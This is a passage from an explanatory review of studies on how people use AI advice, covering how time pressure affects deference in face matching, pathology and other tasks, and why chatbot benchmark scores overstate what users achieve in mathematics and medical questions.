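The gain was significantly larger at 2 seconds than at 10. Participants also changed their answers more often at 2 seconds, on 17.7% of pairs compared with 14.8%. The paper's title calls this increased reliance. But as Hua and colleagues acknowledge, people with less time to look made more mistakes at first, so they had more wrong answers to change. Participants corrected almost the same share of their wrong first answers at every viewing time. The time limit seems to have made people's own judgment worse without making them much more willing to follow the system.

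Participants would have done better to always follow the system's advice. Those who were right about two-thirds of the time knew that the system was right more than nine times in ten, yet they left more than half of their mistakes uncorrected. If people accepted advice to save effort, as one theory holds, they would have accepted all of it, even with 10 seconds to decide.

On the six pairs that the system got wrong, its answer reduced people's accuracy by 44% of the starting value with 2 seconds of viewing time, 45% with 5 seconds and 31% with 10. Hua and colleagues had predicted that people would accept more of the system's errors when they had less time, but the test for this was not significant. With only two system errors per participant at each viewing time, the test could easily have missed a real difference. In an earlier experiment with an easier set of faces, the results were also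 in the predicted directions but not significant.

That test measures whether wrong advice does more damage under time pressure. But q_w also depends on how often people are right before they see the advice, and they are less likely to be right when they have had a poor look at the faces. On the pairs with wrong advice, accuracy averaged over first and final answers fell significantly as viewing time shortened. A rough reconstruction from the published figures puts q_w at about 35% after 10 seconds and 23% after 2 seconds, while q_c stays between 82% and 84%. Border officers could therefore catch fewer of the system's errors at busy times, even if they are no more inclined to believe it.

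### Ten seconds for a pathologist

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 professionals, nearly all of them pathologists and more than half with over 15 years' experience. They estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. Laboratories need this percentage before a genetic test because a sample with too few tumour cells can give a false negative. Participants first worked without AI, then estimated the same images two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. In both rounds, half of the images came with a 10-second countdown.

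*When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), an earlier paper that appears to describe the same experiment, explains the 10-second limit. The researchers calculated that entering an estimate takes about 7 seconds, but pilot participants found a 7-second timer too fast, so the researchers used the average time of the fastest pilot participant. The image blurred after three-quarters of the allowed time, but late answers still counted.

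The AI's errors in this experiment were real and came from a distribution shift. Rosbach and colleagues trained the model on one collection of breast cancer images, then used it on images from that collection and two others, one of which contained bowel cancer images. Its cell detections were highly accurate on about half of the images and poor on the rest. Of the experiments with time limits described here, this one is closest to the nurse's situation with altered patients.

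Without AI, the experts' estimates were off by 13.6 percentage points on average with no countdown and 15.3 with one. With AI, the average errors were 11.7 and 12.2. The AI made the experts more accurate overall. The countdown seemed to reduce their accuracy less when they had the AI's help, but that difference was not statistically significant.

To count harmful advice, Rosbach and colleagues treated an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum for one method of DNA sequencing. In 38 of the 560 judgments made with AI (about 7%), an expert who had been right without AI gave a wrong answer after seeing a wrong one from the AI. Half of these occurred under the countdown, so time pressure did not make them more frequent. In another 29 judgments, experts corrected a wrong answer after seeing correct advice. By this measure, the AI did slightly more harm than good, although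 it reduced the average error.

The 7% is a share of all judgments, including those where the AI was right, so it does not mean that q_w was 93%. It may also overstate the AI's influence, because experts often give different estimates for the same image on different days. No group repeated the task without AI to show how often that happened.

When experts made a mistake by following the AI, their estimates were off by an average of 19.4 points without the countdown and 27.8 points with it. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure makes automation bias more severe. That is possible, but the comparison is only descriptive, and the difference could easily be due to chance because each average comes from 19 judgments that varied widely.

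There is better evidence that the experts moved closer to the AI's estimates under the countdown. Researchers measure such movement with the *weight of advice*, which is the share of the distance between a person's first estimate and the advice that the person then covers:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If a pathologist first estimates 20% tumour cells, sees an AI estimate of 40% and settles on 30%, the weight is 0.5. A weight of 0 means that the advice did not change the estimate, and a weight of 1 means that the person adopted the advice completely. The formula is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice. The weight can also fall below 0 if someone moves away from the advice, or rise above 1 if they move past it. Rosbach and colleagues therefore used a variant that always lies between 0 and 1. They divided the distance a person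 moved by the sum of that distance and the distance between the final estimate and the advice.

Participants gave the AI an average weight of 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it, a small but statistically significant difference. More experienced participants gave the AI less weight, as did those who had been more confident when working alone.

Whether a higher weight of advice is good depends on the quality of the advice. In a separate analysis, experts gave the AI's estimate a weight of 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than their first estimate, and 0.30 when it was further away. This suggests that experts could partly tell good advice from bad, even if they could not disregard the bad advice. Some of the difference may be an artefact, however. An expert whose first estimate was unusually poor would probably come closer to the truth on a second look anyway, and the AI is also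 likely to be closer in those cases.

Experts gave the AI's estimate more weight when it shared their mistakes. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* looked only at images on which an expert was wrong both alone and with the AI. Experts gave the AI's estimate a weight of 0.60 when it was close to their first estimate and wrong in the same direction, compared with 0.43 when it was further away. Shared errors limit what a person and a model can achieve together, and here they also seem to have made the model more persuasive.

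### Advice before or after one's own answer

The pathologists could use the AI's estimate as soon as they saw the image, whereas people matching faces had to commit to an answer first. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024) compared the two arrangements directly. Online participants prescribed medicines for imaginary sick aliens by applying logical rules to each alien's symptoms. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% and a wrong one 20%. A second-best medicine earned half a point, so the AI scored 0.70 on average.

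The experiment created time pressure with two clocks. One counted down the whole session. The other showed a recommended limit of 60 seconds per alien, then turned red and counted into negative numbers, though participants could still answer late. People without clocks took 76 to 86 seconds on average, so the recommended limit was tight for most people.

In the larger of the two experiments, 316 people worked for 20 minutes, either with or without the clocks.

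| | Score, no clocks | Score, clocks | Overreliance, no clocks | Overreliance, clocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.66 | 0.51 | | |
| Advice first | 0.77 | 0.74 | 41% | 59% |
| Own answer first | 0.79 | 0.76 | 36% | 44% |

Overreliance here is the share of second-best and wrong recommendations that people followed. The clocks significantly increased overreliance among people who saw the advice first. Under time pressure, these people also overrelied significantly more than those who answered first. This is better evidence for answering first under time pressure than the experiments by Agudo and colleagues, where everyone ended up about equally accurate. However, with the clocks running, people who answered first took 55 seconds per alien, compared with 41 seconds for those who saw the advice first, and their final scores were not significantly better.

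Time limits lowered scores by 15 points out of 100 for people without AI but by only about 3 for people with AI. People with AI followed more bad recommendations under time limits, but the AI also prevented most of the mistakes that people make when they hurry. An average score would therefore hide much of the rise in overreliance.

The smaller experiment, with 159 people, switched the clocks on and off every five minutes. Overreliance on advice that came first was 51% without the clocks and 56% with them, which was not a significant difference. Swaroop and colleagues found a likely reason, which is that people who had worked under the clocks kept the same pace and habits after the clocks disappeared. If ward staff do the same, they may treat a warning score in quiet hours the way they do in the busiest ones.

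When people answer before seeing the AI's advice, time can run short either before that first answer or while they revise it. Swaroop and colleagues summarise a 2023 study by Cao and others that varied the time for each stage separately. Having less time to look at the case before the first answer did not consistently make people rely more on the AI, but having less time to revise the answer after seeing the advice usually made them rely on it less. This makes sense because people who must decide immediately can keep the answer they already have.

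When the advice comes first, people can simply keep it. Psychologists call it *anchoring* when people start from the first figure or answer they see and adjust it too little. Adjusting takes effort, so a deadline may cut it short. In a 2022 study by Rastogi and others, people predicted students' performance with an AI's help. Rosbach and colleagues report that time limits made it harder for participants to move away from the AI's prediction, and that people who knew more about the subject did so more easily.

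Time pressure can also make people worse at using advice without changing how willing they are to follow it. In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Haduong and Smith (2024) asked 302 online workers whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, a task on which people can barely do better than chance. The workers answered first, saw the AI's verdict and then answered again. The AI was wrong on half of the reviews, and the workers did not know how accurate it was. In one condition, they earned a 50-cent bonus only if they answered correctly within 30 seconds.

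Haduong and Smith measured how often people corrected a wrong first answer after correct advice, and how often they kept a correct answer despite wrong advice. Both rates fell significantly under the time limit when the advice came with a language model's written explanation. The workers took 20 seconds on average, compared with 30 in the other conditions, so many hurried more than they needed to.

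Higher stakes did not make the workers more careful. In another condition, they lost 80 cents for each wrong answer. When the advice was wrong, those who saw no explanation then kept their correct answers less often by 6%, and those who saw a written explanation by 8%. According to the theory by Bansal and colleagues, a larger penalty should have made them accept advice less readily. The penalty may have undermined their confidence in their own answers, which they had little reason to trust on this task.

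### When people do not lean on the aid

Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, found no sign that people depended more on an automated aid when they had less time. Forty-five novices searched X-ray images of bags for guns and knives, with 5 or 10 seconds per bag. For half of the bags, they first saw the output of an aid that was right 85% of the time. They could see only a small part of the image at once, through a window they moved with the mouse, which let the researchers record how much of each bag they had searched.

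Participants judged 90.4% of the bags correctly with a 10-second limit and 83.7% with a 5-second limit. The aid lowered their accuracy slightly, from 88.3% to 86.3%, and its effect did not differ significantly between the two limits. When participants had the aid, they also stopped searching sooner in bags without a weapon.

The shorter limit mainly made people miss weapons, which matters more at an airport than a needless bag search. Some of the extra misses may be due to the experiment's rules, which counted a bag as clear if the participant ran out of time. At a real checkpoint, a screener who runs out of time can stop the belt.

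Earlier studies by Stephen Rice and others, including one from 2008, found that people depended more on automation under time pressure. Rieger and colleagues offer two reasons for the different results. The earlier studies used much stricter time limits, which may have forced people to depend on the aid. The luggage task was also easy enough that participants working alone were more accurate than the aid alone, so it was sensible not to rely on it more.

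Rieger and Manzey, two of the same researchers, had already reported the opposite of Rice's result. Rosbach and colleagues cite their study, *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids* (2022, online since 2020), as showing that people relied on automation less when time was short. Hua and colleagues, however, describe an experiment with medical X-rays in which people under time pressure searched less when they had an aid. The aid was highly reliable and offset the harm that the time limit would otherwise have done.

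### Why the results differ

| Task | Participants | Time limit | How often the AI was right | When the advice came | What people did with less time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face matching | 129 laypeople | 2, 5 or 10 seconds to view | 92.3%, disclosed | After a first answer | Switched to the AI's answer more often, mainly because more first answers were wrong |
| Tumour cells | 28 experts | 10 seconds per image | Accurate on about half of the images | With the image | Moved slightly closer to the AI's estimate |
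| Logic puzzles | 316 laypeople | 60 seconds recommended | 60% best answer, 20% second-best | Before or after a first answer | Followed more bad advice, clearly so only when it came first |
| Hotel reviews | 302 laypeople | 30 seconds to earn a bonus | 50%, not disclosed | After a first answer | Used both correct and wrong advice less well if it came with a written explanation |
| Luggage | 45 laypeople | 5 or 10 seconds per bag | 85% | Before the image | Relied on the aid no more than before |

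Much of the disagreement probably comes from whether the limit applies to looking at the case or to considering the advice. A single countdown for the whole decision, as in the pathology and luggage experiments, lets people choose which to cut short. How short the limit is also matters. People usually match a pair of faces in 5 or 6 seconds without a limit, so the 10-second condition hardly limited them, and the experiment compared hurried people with unhurried ones only at 2 seconds.

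When time runs out, the easiest answer to give is the person's own if they answered before seeing the AI's advice, and usually the AI's if its answer was already on the screen. The logic puzzle study and the study by Cao and others both fit this explanation. They are the most useful evidence for it because each varied the order of the advice or the stage within one experiment.

Checking advice also takes much longer in some tasks than in others. If an aid says that a bag contains a gun, a screener who looks in the right place will see whether it does. In the logic puzzles, people could easily verify that a recommended medicine was correct, but to find out whether it was the best, they also had to work through the other rules. In face matching, people couldn't check the advice because the faces had disappeared by the time they saw it. Time pressure should increase deference most when a check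 is possible but takes slightly longer than the limit allows. None of these experiments tested that prediction by changing only the difficulty of the check.

People's knowledge of the AI's accuracy should matter too, but mainly in comparison with their own accuracy. Hurried participants in the face matching task were 30 points less accurate than the system, and they knew its accuracy. Luggage screeners were warned only that the aid could make mistakes, but after each block of bags they saw their own percentage of correct answers, which gave them some idea of how little they needed the aid. Knowing the AI's accuracy evidently isn't enough to produce the right amount of reliance, since the face matchers still rejected so much correct advice.

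These explanations fit the results, but the experiments differ in all four respects, as well as in their participants and measures. Apart from the order and stage of the advice, comparing the experiments cannot show which difference matters most. It does show that people do not always trust AI more under time pressure.

### What deference does to q_c and q_w

Suppose that time pressure only makes the nurse more deferential, which raises q_c and lowers q_w. The steady nurse kept 90% of correct advice and corrected 50% of wrong advice. In a hurry, the same nurse might keep 95% and correct 30%. (These are again invented figures.)

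| | AI alone | Nurse with time | Nurse in a hurry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard patients, either model | 90% | 86% | 88.5% |
| Altered patients, model B | 85% | 84% | 85.3% |
| Altered patients, model A | 70% | 78% | 75.5% |

People who defer more to a model benefit more from its correct advice and repeat more of its errors. For standard patients, the hurried nurse makes better decisions than the unhurried one, because the AI is usually right. For altered patients with model A, the hurried nurse does worse. With these rates, time pressure improves decisions when the AI is right more than 80% of the time and worsens them when it is right less often. A hospital that tested its warning score only on standard patients would conclude that time pressure does no harm, and would be wrong about the altered patients, for whom robustness matters.

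The choice of model also matters more under time pressure. Model B's advantage on altered patients grows from 6 points to almost 10, because the pass-through rate rises from 0.40 to 0.65. That is a reason to choose the more robust model for wards where clinicians must decide quickly.

In the face-matching experiment, however, the time limit made people's own judgment worse rather than simply making them more deferential, so q_w fell and q_c barely changed. If the reconstructed rates held for models A and B, cutting the viewing time from 10 seconds to 2 would lower final accuracy by about 3 points with model B and almost 5 with model A. Model B would still rank first, and its lead would grow from about 7 points to 9. In the hotel-review experiment, people who read a written explanation became worse at both taking correct advice and resisting wrong advice, so q_c and q_w probably both fell.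 If people had little time to revise their answers, q_w could instead rise and q_c fall, and less of model B's advantage would then carry over to final decisions about patients.

Evaluators therefore can't apply one standard correction for time pressure to rates measured without it. They need to measure both rates under the kind of time limit that people will face. They also need enough wrong advice to estimate q_w, which is difficult when the AI is highly accurate. The AI in the face matching experiment was 92.3% accurate, so the 258 decisions on wrong advice at each viewing time all concerned the same six pairs of faces. More participants would not have shown how people respond to other errors.

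### Countdown timers and caseloads

Four of the five experiments in the table recruited laypeople, who may be fair substitutes for many of the people who check identity documents. Hua and colleagues note that professionals who regularly check faces are often no better at it than people who have never done so, although specially trained facial examiners are. Laypeople are a poor substitute for pathologists, however. Among the pathologists, those with more experience relied less on the AI, and Rastogi and others found that relevant knowledge made it easier to reject a wrong prediction. Experiments with laypeople may therefore overstate how much experts defer to AI in their own field, though perhaps not in a specialty they have never worked in.

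Despite their experience, the pathologists too gave the AI more weight when the countdown was running. But the AI they used was often inaccurate, they had volunteered through a professional network, and no patient depended on their answers. Rosbach and colleagues suggest that participants may have been less diligent than they would be at work.

A countdown is also a poor imitation of a heavy caseload. Rosbach and colleagues point out that pathologists' deadlines depend on how many samples they have to read. Reported targets at passport control are 40 to 70 seconds per passenger. Someone with a full queue can spend 5 seconds on an easy case and save the rest of the time for a doubtful one, but a fixed limit for each case prevents this. This freedom could raise q_w if people can tell which advice to doubt. It would help little with plausible errors, because those cases look easy.

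Working through a queue may be harder in other ways. Hua and colleagues cite earlier research in which a single time limit for a whole set of faces did more harm than a limit on each pair, and they recommend testing the whole-set limit with AI advice. A shift also brings fatigue, interruptions and the kind of stress that ambulance crews describe, which a few minutes with a timer cannot reproduce. The clinical search-engine experiment by van der Vegt and colleagues uses a more realistic task, but it also limits the time for each question separately.

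The finding most likely to hold outside the laboratory is that time pressure makes people's own judgment less accurate. Unaided accuracy fell under tighter limits in face matching, pathology and the logic puzzles, among experts as well as laypeople. How much more people defer to advice under time pressure is far less certain, because it depends on the order of the advice and on whether they can put a case aside and return to it. A nurse can often return to a patient ten minutes later, whereas a participant can't return to an image that has blurred.

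## Studies that compare benchmark scores with what users achieve

In the experiments with time limits, researchers prepared the advice beforehand, so everyone who saw a case got the same recommendation. A chatbot gives advice only when asked, and its answer depends on how the user asks. Several research teams have scored chatbots alone and then with users, on the same or closely matched tasks. The two scores usually differ, partly because users reject correct answers and partly because they never receive them.

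### Exam questions turned into conversations

MMLU is a widely used benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. For *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) gave 396 MMLU questions to online workers. Each worker answered three questions alone and nine with a chatbot, either GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b. Workers wrote their own messages, could not copy and paste the question, and earned 10 cents for each correct answer. For the nine chatbot questions, some workers could use the chatbot immediately, while others had to answer alone first. Kong and colleagues later used the workers' answers to test their theory of shared evidence.

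Chang and colleagues scored the models alone in more than one way. The conventional method, which lets the model reply only with the letter of an option, gave scores that differed from the users' accuracy by 21 percentage points on average. The average difference fell to 10 points when the model could reply freely to the full question and a second program picked out its answer, so part of the gap came from the answer format. On elementary mathematics questions, Llama got 43% right when it could give only a letter and 88% when it could reply freely. People using it got 86%.

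The table gives the scores with free replies, and the scores of workers who went straight to the chatbot.

| Subject | GPT-4o alone | Users with GPT-4o | Llama alone | Users with Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary mathematics | 99% | 92% | 88% | 86% |
| High school mathematics | 85% | 70% | 64% | 62% |
| College mathematics | 73% | 52% | 41% | 46% |
| Conceptual physics | 97% | 84% | 62% | 67% |
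| Moral scenarios | 72% | 79% | 49% | 72% |

GPT-4o's accuracy in mathematics and physics did not carry over to its users, who did clearly worse than the model. Llama's users roughly matched the model in mathematics and beat it by 23 points on the moral scenarios. That lead is less impressive given that workers in the same group who answered moral questions on their own were right 79% of the time.

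Users did better with GPT-4o in every subject in the table, so the ranking of the models held. But the average gap between the models shrank from 25 points to 9, and to 5 among workers who answered alone first, so roughly a fifth to a third of GPT-4o's advantage reached the final answers. Someone choosing between an expensive model and a cheap one might reasonably decide the difference isn't worth paying for.

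The models' scores also poorly predicted which questions users would get wrong. Across questions, the correlation between the model's accuracy and the users' accuracy was about 0.45. Chang and colleagues calculate that it would have been around 0.9 if users had simply passed on the model's answers. Using people's unaided accuracy on each question as a second predictor raised the correlation only to 0.55–0.63. A robustness test that reports results case by case could therefore list every error the model makes without showing where its users would fail.

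To find out why, Chang and colleagues had another copy of GPT-4o classify the conversations. Only 34% matched the benchmark's assumption that the user repeats the question almost exactly, the model answers and the user submits that answer. When users got a question wrong that GPT-4o always got right alone, GPT-4o had given them a wrong answer or no clear answer in 64% of the conversations. Users had often asked a related but different question, or left out information needed to solve a mathematics problem.

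The weighted-average formula requires the share of cases in which the user received correct advice, and a chatbot's benchmark score can overstate that share. If it does, an evaluator who uses the score would wrongly conclude that some users rejected correct advice, when they never received it.

Users' own wording sometimes helped the models answer correctly. When users got a question right that the models almost always got wrong alone, the model had given the correct answer in nearly half of the conversations. Overall, the chatbots did more good than harm. Among workers who answered both before and after the conversation, 54% of wrong answers became right and 10% of right answers became wrong.

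### Medical advice for the public

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger gap. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about illnesses that might begin at home and agreed on the right course of action for each, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the medical conditions relevant to each scenario. The researchers then asked 1,298 adults in the UK to imagine they were the patient, choose a course of action and name the conditions that led them to it. Participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ (which searches the internet before answering) or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or a trusted website.

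Given the full scenario, the models alone named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right course of action about as often as the people using the models, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high, which works out to naming one in a little under half of cases.

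| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant condition named, model alone | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Relevant condition mentioned in conversation with a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Right course of action, model alone | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

About three in ten users never saw a relevant condition mentioned during the conversation (middle row). Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 began with incomplete information. The user later supplied the missing details in only 7 of those 16. In one extreme case, two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words. The model told one of them to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

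Users also left out correct conditions that the models had suggested. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Of the conditions users finally named, 39% were correct, so their choices were only slightly more accurate than the models' suggestions. If a relevant condition came up in about 69% of conversations and users named one in about 34%, at most half of the users who saw a relevant condition named it. Their q_c was therefore no higher than about 0.5, compared with about 0.8 for the radiologists in the mammogram experiment.

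The ranking of the three models did not hold either. Llama 3 was best at naming conditions when tested alone, and Command R+ mentioned relevant ones most often in conversation, yet people using Command R+ named the fewest. The differences in conversation and among users could be due to chance, so they don't prove that the ranking reversed, but the models' scores when tested alone gave no useful guidance on which one to offer the public. GPT-4o's 16-point lead over Llama 3 in choosing the course of action also brought no detectable benefit, since neither group of users did significantly better than the control group.

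Bean and colleagues tried two ways to predict the users' results without human participants. In one, they scored the models on 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark of medical licensing questions. These scores were largely unrelated to how users did, and in several cases the models scored above 80% while user accuracy was below 20%. In the other, they replaced the users with a language model told to act as a patient. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, nearly twice as often as real people. For individual scenarios, the simulated patients' results only weakly predicted which actions real people chose and did not predict which conditions they named.

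Simulation may still be worth pursuing. Chang and colleagues trained a simulated user on real conversations, which raised the correlation with real users' accuracy on new questions from about 0.4 to about 0.64. But that simulator learned from people answering the same kind of question with the same two chatbots. To build one for nurses under time pressure, a hospital would first have to record many nurses working under those conditions.

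The comparison is somewhat unfair to users. An answer counted as correct if it contained at least one relevant condition, and wrong guesses carried no penalty, so listing more conditions improved the chance of being correct, but users named only 1.33 on average. Bean and colleagues collected their data in autumn 2024, so the models are also old. Newer models may ask better questions and give clearer advice, but the MedQA result is a reason not to infer this from higher exam scores.

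### How the accuracy fell from 95% to 34%

Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, reanalysed these results to find out how much of the fall better benchmarks could have predicted. They distinguish two kinds of assumption behind using a benchmark to predict results in practice. *Task assumptions* concern the conversation, such as whether users describe their symptoms as fully as a doctor would. Researchers can test them by collecting real conversations. *Outcome assumptions* concern what happens after the advice, such as whether people follow it. Testing these requires data on people's decisions or health. For example, in a trial by Abaluck and others with health workers, favourable opinions of AI advice did not lead to better use of medical tests.

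Raman and colleagues relaxed the assumptions one at a time:

1. With the doctors' complete descriptions, the models named a relevant condition in 95% of cases.
2. With a single message in the patients' own words, they did so in 83%, a loss of 12 points.
3. With a conversation of several messages, the figure fell to 64%, a loss of another 19 points.
4. When users gave the final answer, it fell to 34%, a loss of another 30 points.

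By this account, task assumptions explain 31 points of the fall and outcome assumptions 30. A benchmark with realistic conversations could have revealed about half of the problem. Only a study of people's decisions could have revealed the rest. (Raman and colleagues also propose a form for documenting such assumptions and a staged procedure for testing them.)

The second step is in effect a robustness test, because it keeps the illness and the right answer the same and changes only the wording, from a doctor's to a patient's. A developer could run it without users present, as long as real people had written the messages. This suggests that some of what looks like human failure is the model's lack of robustness to ordinary human input.

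The equal split depends on the order of the steps. Raman and colleagues acknowledge this for the individual assumptions but say that the total for the task assumptions doesn't depend on the order. That is true only if users' decisions always come last. Suppose users' decisions came first instead, so that users read the models' answers to the doctors' descriptions. If users named a relevant condition only when the model did, and did so in 53% of those cases (34/64), as in the real study, their accuracy would be about 50%. Users' decisions would then account for 45 points of the fall and the realistic conversations for 16.

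Both orders are valid. The first shows what an evaluator learns by improving the benchmark before testing with users. The second suggests that better conversations alone would raise final accuracy only from 34% to about 50%, because people would still fail to use nearly half of the correct suggestions.

The figure of 64% is also uncertain. In Bean and colleagues' count, the model mentioned a relevant condition in an average of 69% of conversations, which would change the split to 26 and 35 points. It is also odd that accuracy falls when users can send more messages, since they can then add missing symptoms. In a few conversations, Bean and colleagues saw models add wrong suggestions after users gave more details, but Raman and colleagues explain their calculation too briefly to show whether this accounts for a 19-point loss. They present the analysis as an illustration and warn that the numbers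 may not apply elsewhere. Their distinction between the two kinds of assumption is more useful than the number of points they assign to each.

### Physicians with GPT-4

Physicians should know which symptoms to mention, even if members of the public may not. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomly assigned 50 US physicians to diagnose cases using either their usual resources alone or those resources plus GPT-4. They ran the trial in late 2023, so it is little evidence of what current models can do, but it prompted much of the later research. Reviewers scored the physicians' reasoning as well as their final diagnoses, without knowing who had used GPT-4.

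Physicians had a median score of 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. After statistical adjustment, those with GPT-4 scored 2 points higher (95% confidence interval −4 to 8), so the trial could not rule out a modest benefit. GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%.

GPT-4 scored 92% with a prompt that the researchers had refined over several attempts and entered with the full text of each case. The physicians wrote their own prompts without training, and a fifth of those with access to GPT-4 had never used it before. Goh and colleagues suggest that the wording of the prompts may explain the gap. If so, the gap is partly due to a failed task assumption. The score does not show how much of the gap arose because physicians received worse answers and how much because they rejected good ones.

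Later trials were more favourable. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* tested 92 physicians on decisions about treatment and further care, many of which have no single right answer. GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2), according to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*. *From Tool to Teammate* returned to diagnosis, using a version of GPT-4 instructed to collaborate with the physician. This version improved diagnoses whether it gave the first or second opinion, according to *AI Consilium* (2026). Physicians with the AI did not clearly do better than the AI alone in either trial.

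All three trials used GPT-4, but the benefit to physicians ranged from almost none to clear. The tasks and scoring differed, so the whole difference can't be attributed to the design of the advice. But *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* also found that the format of GPT-4's explanations affected how well physicians diagnosed radiology cases. When a hospital changes how the advice appears on the screen, the benchmark score stays the same, but q_c and q_w may change.

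### Quiz teams that beat their AIs

In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) report a case in which people and AI together did better than either alone. They ran two quiz tournaments in which small teams of experienced players (23 in total) worked with AI systems that other people had built for the event. For one type of question, each team first agreed on its own answer, then saw the answers of two AIs, each with a confidence score and an explanation, and gave a final answer after discussion.

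| Answer | Share right |
|---|---|
| Players before seeing the AIs | 42.8% |
| One of the two AIs, picked at random | 59.4% |
| The better of the two AIs on each question | 77.6% |
| Players or either AI right at first | 81.2% |
| Team's final answer | 81.7% |

The 77.6% is a demanding standard, because reaching it with the AIs' answers alone would require always knowing which AI to believe. The teams beat it because the players knew some correct answers that neither AI gave. In 5.5% of cases they also worked out a correct answer that neither they nor the AIs had given at first. Players kept 98% of their own correct answers after seeing the AIs' suggestions, and adopted a correct AI answer about 94% of the time.

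Many features of the tournament helped. The question writers chose topics on which people and AIs have different weaknesses, so players and AIs shared fewer errors than a nurse and a warning score would if both relied on the same vital signs. The AIs received the questions exactly as written, so players could not leave out details when asking them. Players were experts at this kind of question and improved with practice. When the two AIs disagreed, the rate at which players picked the right one rose from 27% to 75% over the rounds.

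Players could also use a second AI to check the first. They switched to the correct answer 82% of the time when both AIs gave it, but only 45% of the time when just one did. When one AI gave the same wrong answer as the player, however, players failed to adopt the other AI's correct answer 64.5% of the time. The pathologists in the experiment by Rosbach and colleagues likewise gave more weight to an AI that made the same errors they did.

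This study comes closer to a robustness test than the others because the writers designed the questions to expose known weaknesses. But Gor and colleagues did not have the same teams answer a set of ordinary questions, so nobody can calculate how much accuracy the AIs or the teams lost. Quiz players discussing answers as a team also work in very different conditions from a nurse alone with a patient.

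### What hundreds of experiments show on average

A small set of studies can easily be unrepresentative. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) built a meta-analysis that updates itself as new experiments with generative AI appear. AI agents search for papers, read them and extract the results. The October 2026 version covers 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. Their earlier meta-analysis, from 2024, pooled 370 effect sizes, mostly from studies of older kinds of AI.

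Both use Hedges' *g*, which puts results measured on different scales, such as diagnostic accuracy and essay quality, into a common unit. It divides the difference between two average scores by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores vary, and corrects for small samples.

| Comparison | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI, compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 (95% CI 0.45 to 0.61) |
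| People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 (95% CI −0.52 to −0.18) |

Goh and colleagues planned their trial around a standard deviation of about 16 points. On that scale, the 2026 figures would mean that people score about 9 points higher with AI than without it, but about 6 points lower than the better of the two alone. So AI usually helps people, but when the AI is more accurate than they are, its accuracy alone is usually higher than what they will achieve with it.

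The second figure is less certain than the first. It rests on only 171 effect sizes, because fewer than a tenth of the comparisons included the AI's score alone. Choosing the better of two measured scores also slightly overstates that score, because luck partly determines which is higher. In both versions of the analysis, over 90% of the variation in results reflects real differences between studies rather than chance. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) also stress this about the 2024 version in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*. Results vary so much between experiments that an average across these tasks can't predict the result on a particular ward. Vaccaro and colleagues add that their AI agents may have made mistakes, and that they themselves checked only 30 papers at each stage.

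In the 2026 analysis, people gained a lot from AI when it outperformed them working alone, but showed no such gain when they outperformed it. This matters for robustness because altered inputs can make a model perform worse than a person it usually outperforms. On standard patients, both of the hospital's models are more accurate than the unaided nurse. On altered patients, model B (85%) is still more accurate than the nurse (75%), but model A (70%) is less accurate. The pooled results therefore suggest that model B would still help with altered patients and that model A might not.

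That is some indirect support for the idea that models keep their benchmark ranking when people use them. The experiments with stronger AIs also differed from the others in their tasks, participants and ways of working, and Vaccaro and colleagues call these analyses exploratory. A direct test would have the same people work on the same cases with both a stronger and a weaker model.

### From accuracy to robustness

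Nearly all of these studies compare accuracy on a single set of tasks. They can show whether a model's level of accuracy carries over to its users and, if they include at least two models, whether the ranking does too. To test whether the drop in accuracy on altered inputs also carries over, researchers would need scores for the model and its users on both standard and altered inputs.

*ChatBench* allows a rough version of this test if college mathematics stands in for the altered inputs and elementary mathematics for the standard ones. From elementary to college mathematics, accuracy fell 26 points for GPT-4o alone and 47 points for Llama alone, but it fell 40 points for users of either model. The drop for Llama's users was therefore close to Llama's own, while GPT-4o's smaller drop did not carry over to its users.

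The college questions were harder rather than altered, so they test robustness only indirectly, and with only 38 of them, the users' scores have margins of error of about 15 points. But the result shows how users could fail to benefit from a model's robustness. In pilot studies, Chang and colleagues noticed that most users found the college questions too hard and tended to accept the chatbot's first answer. If GPT-4o's first answers had been as accurate as its answers to the full question, these users would have scored about 73% instead of 52%. They probably lost much of that difference by rephrasing problems they did not understand. A nurse describing an unfamiliar kind of patient might likewise leave out the important symptom.

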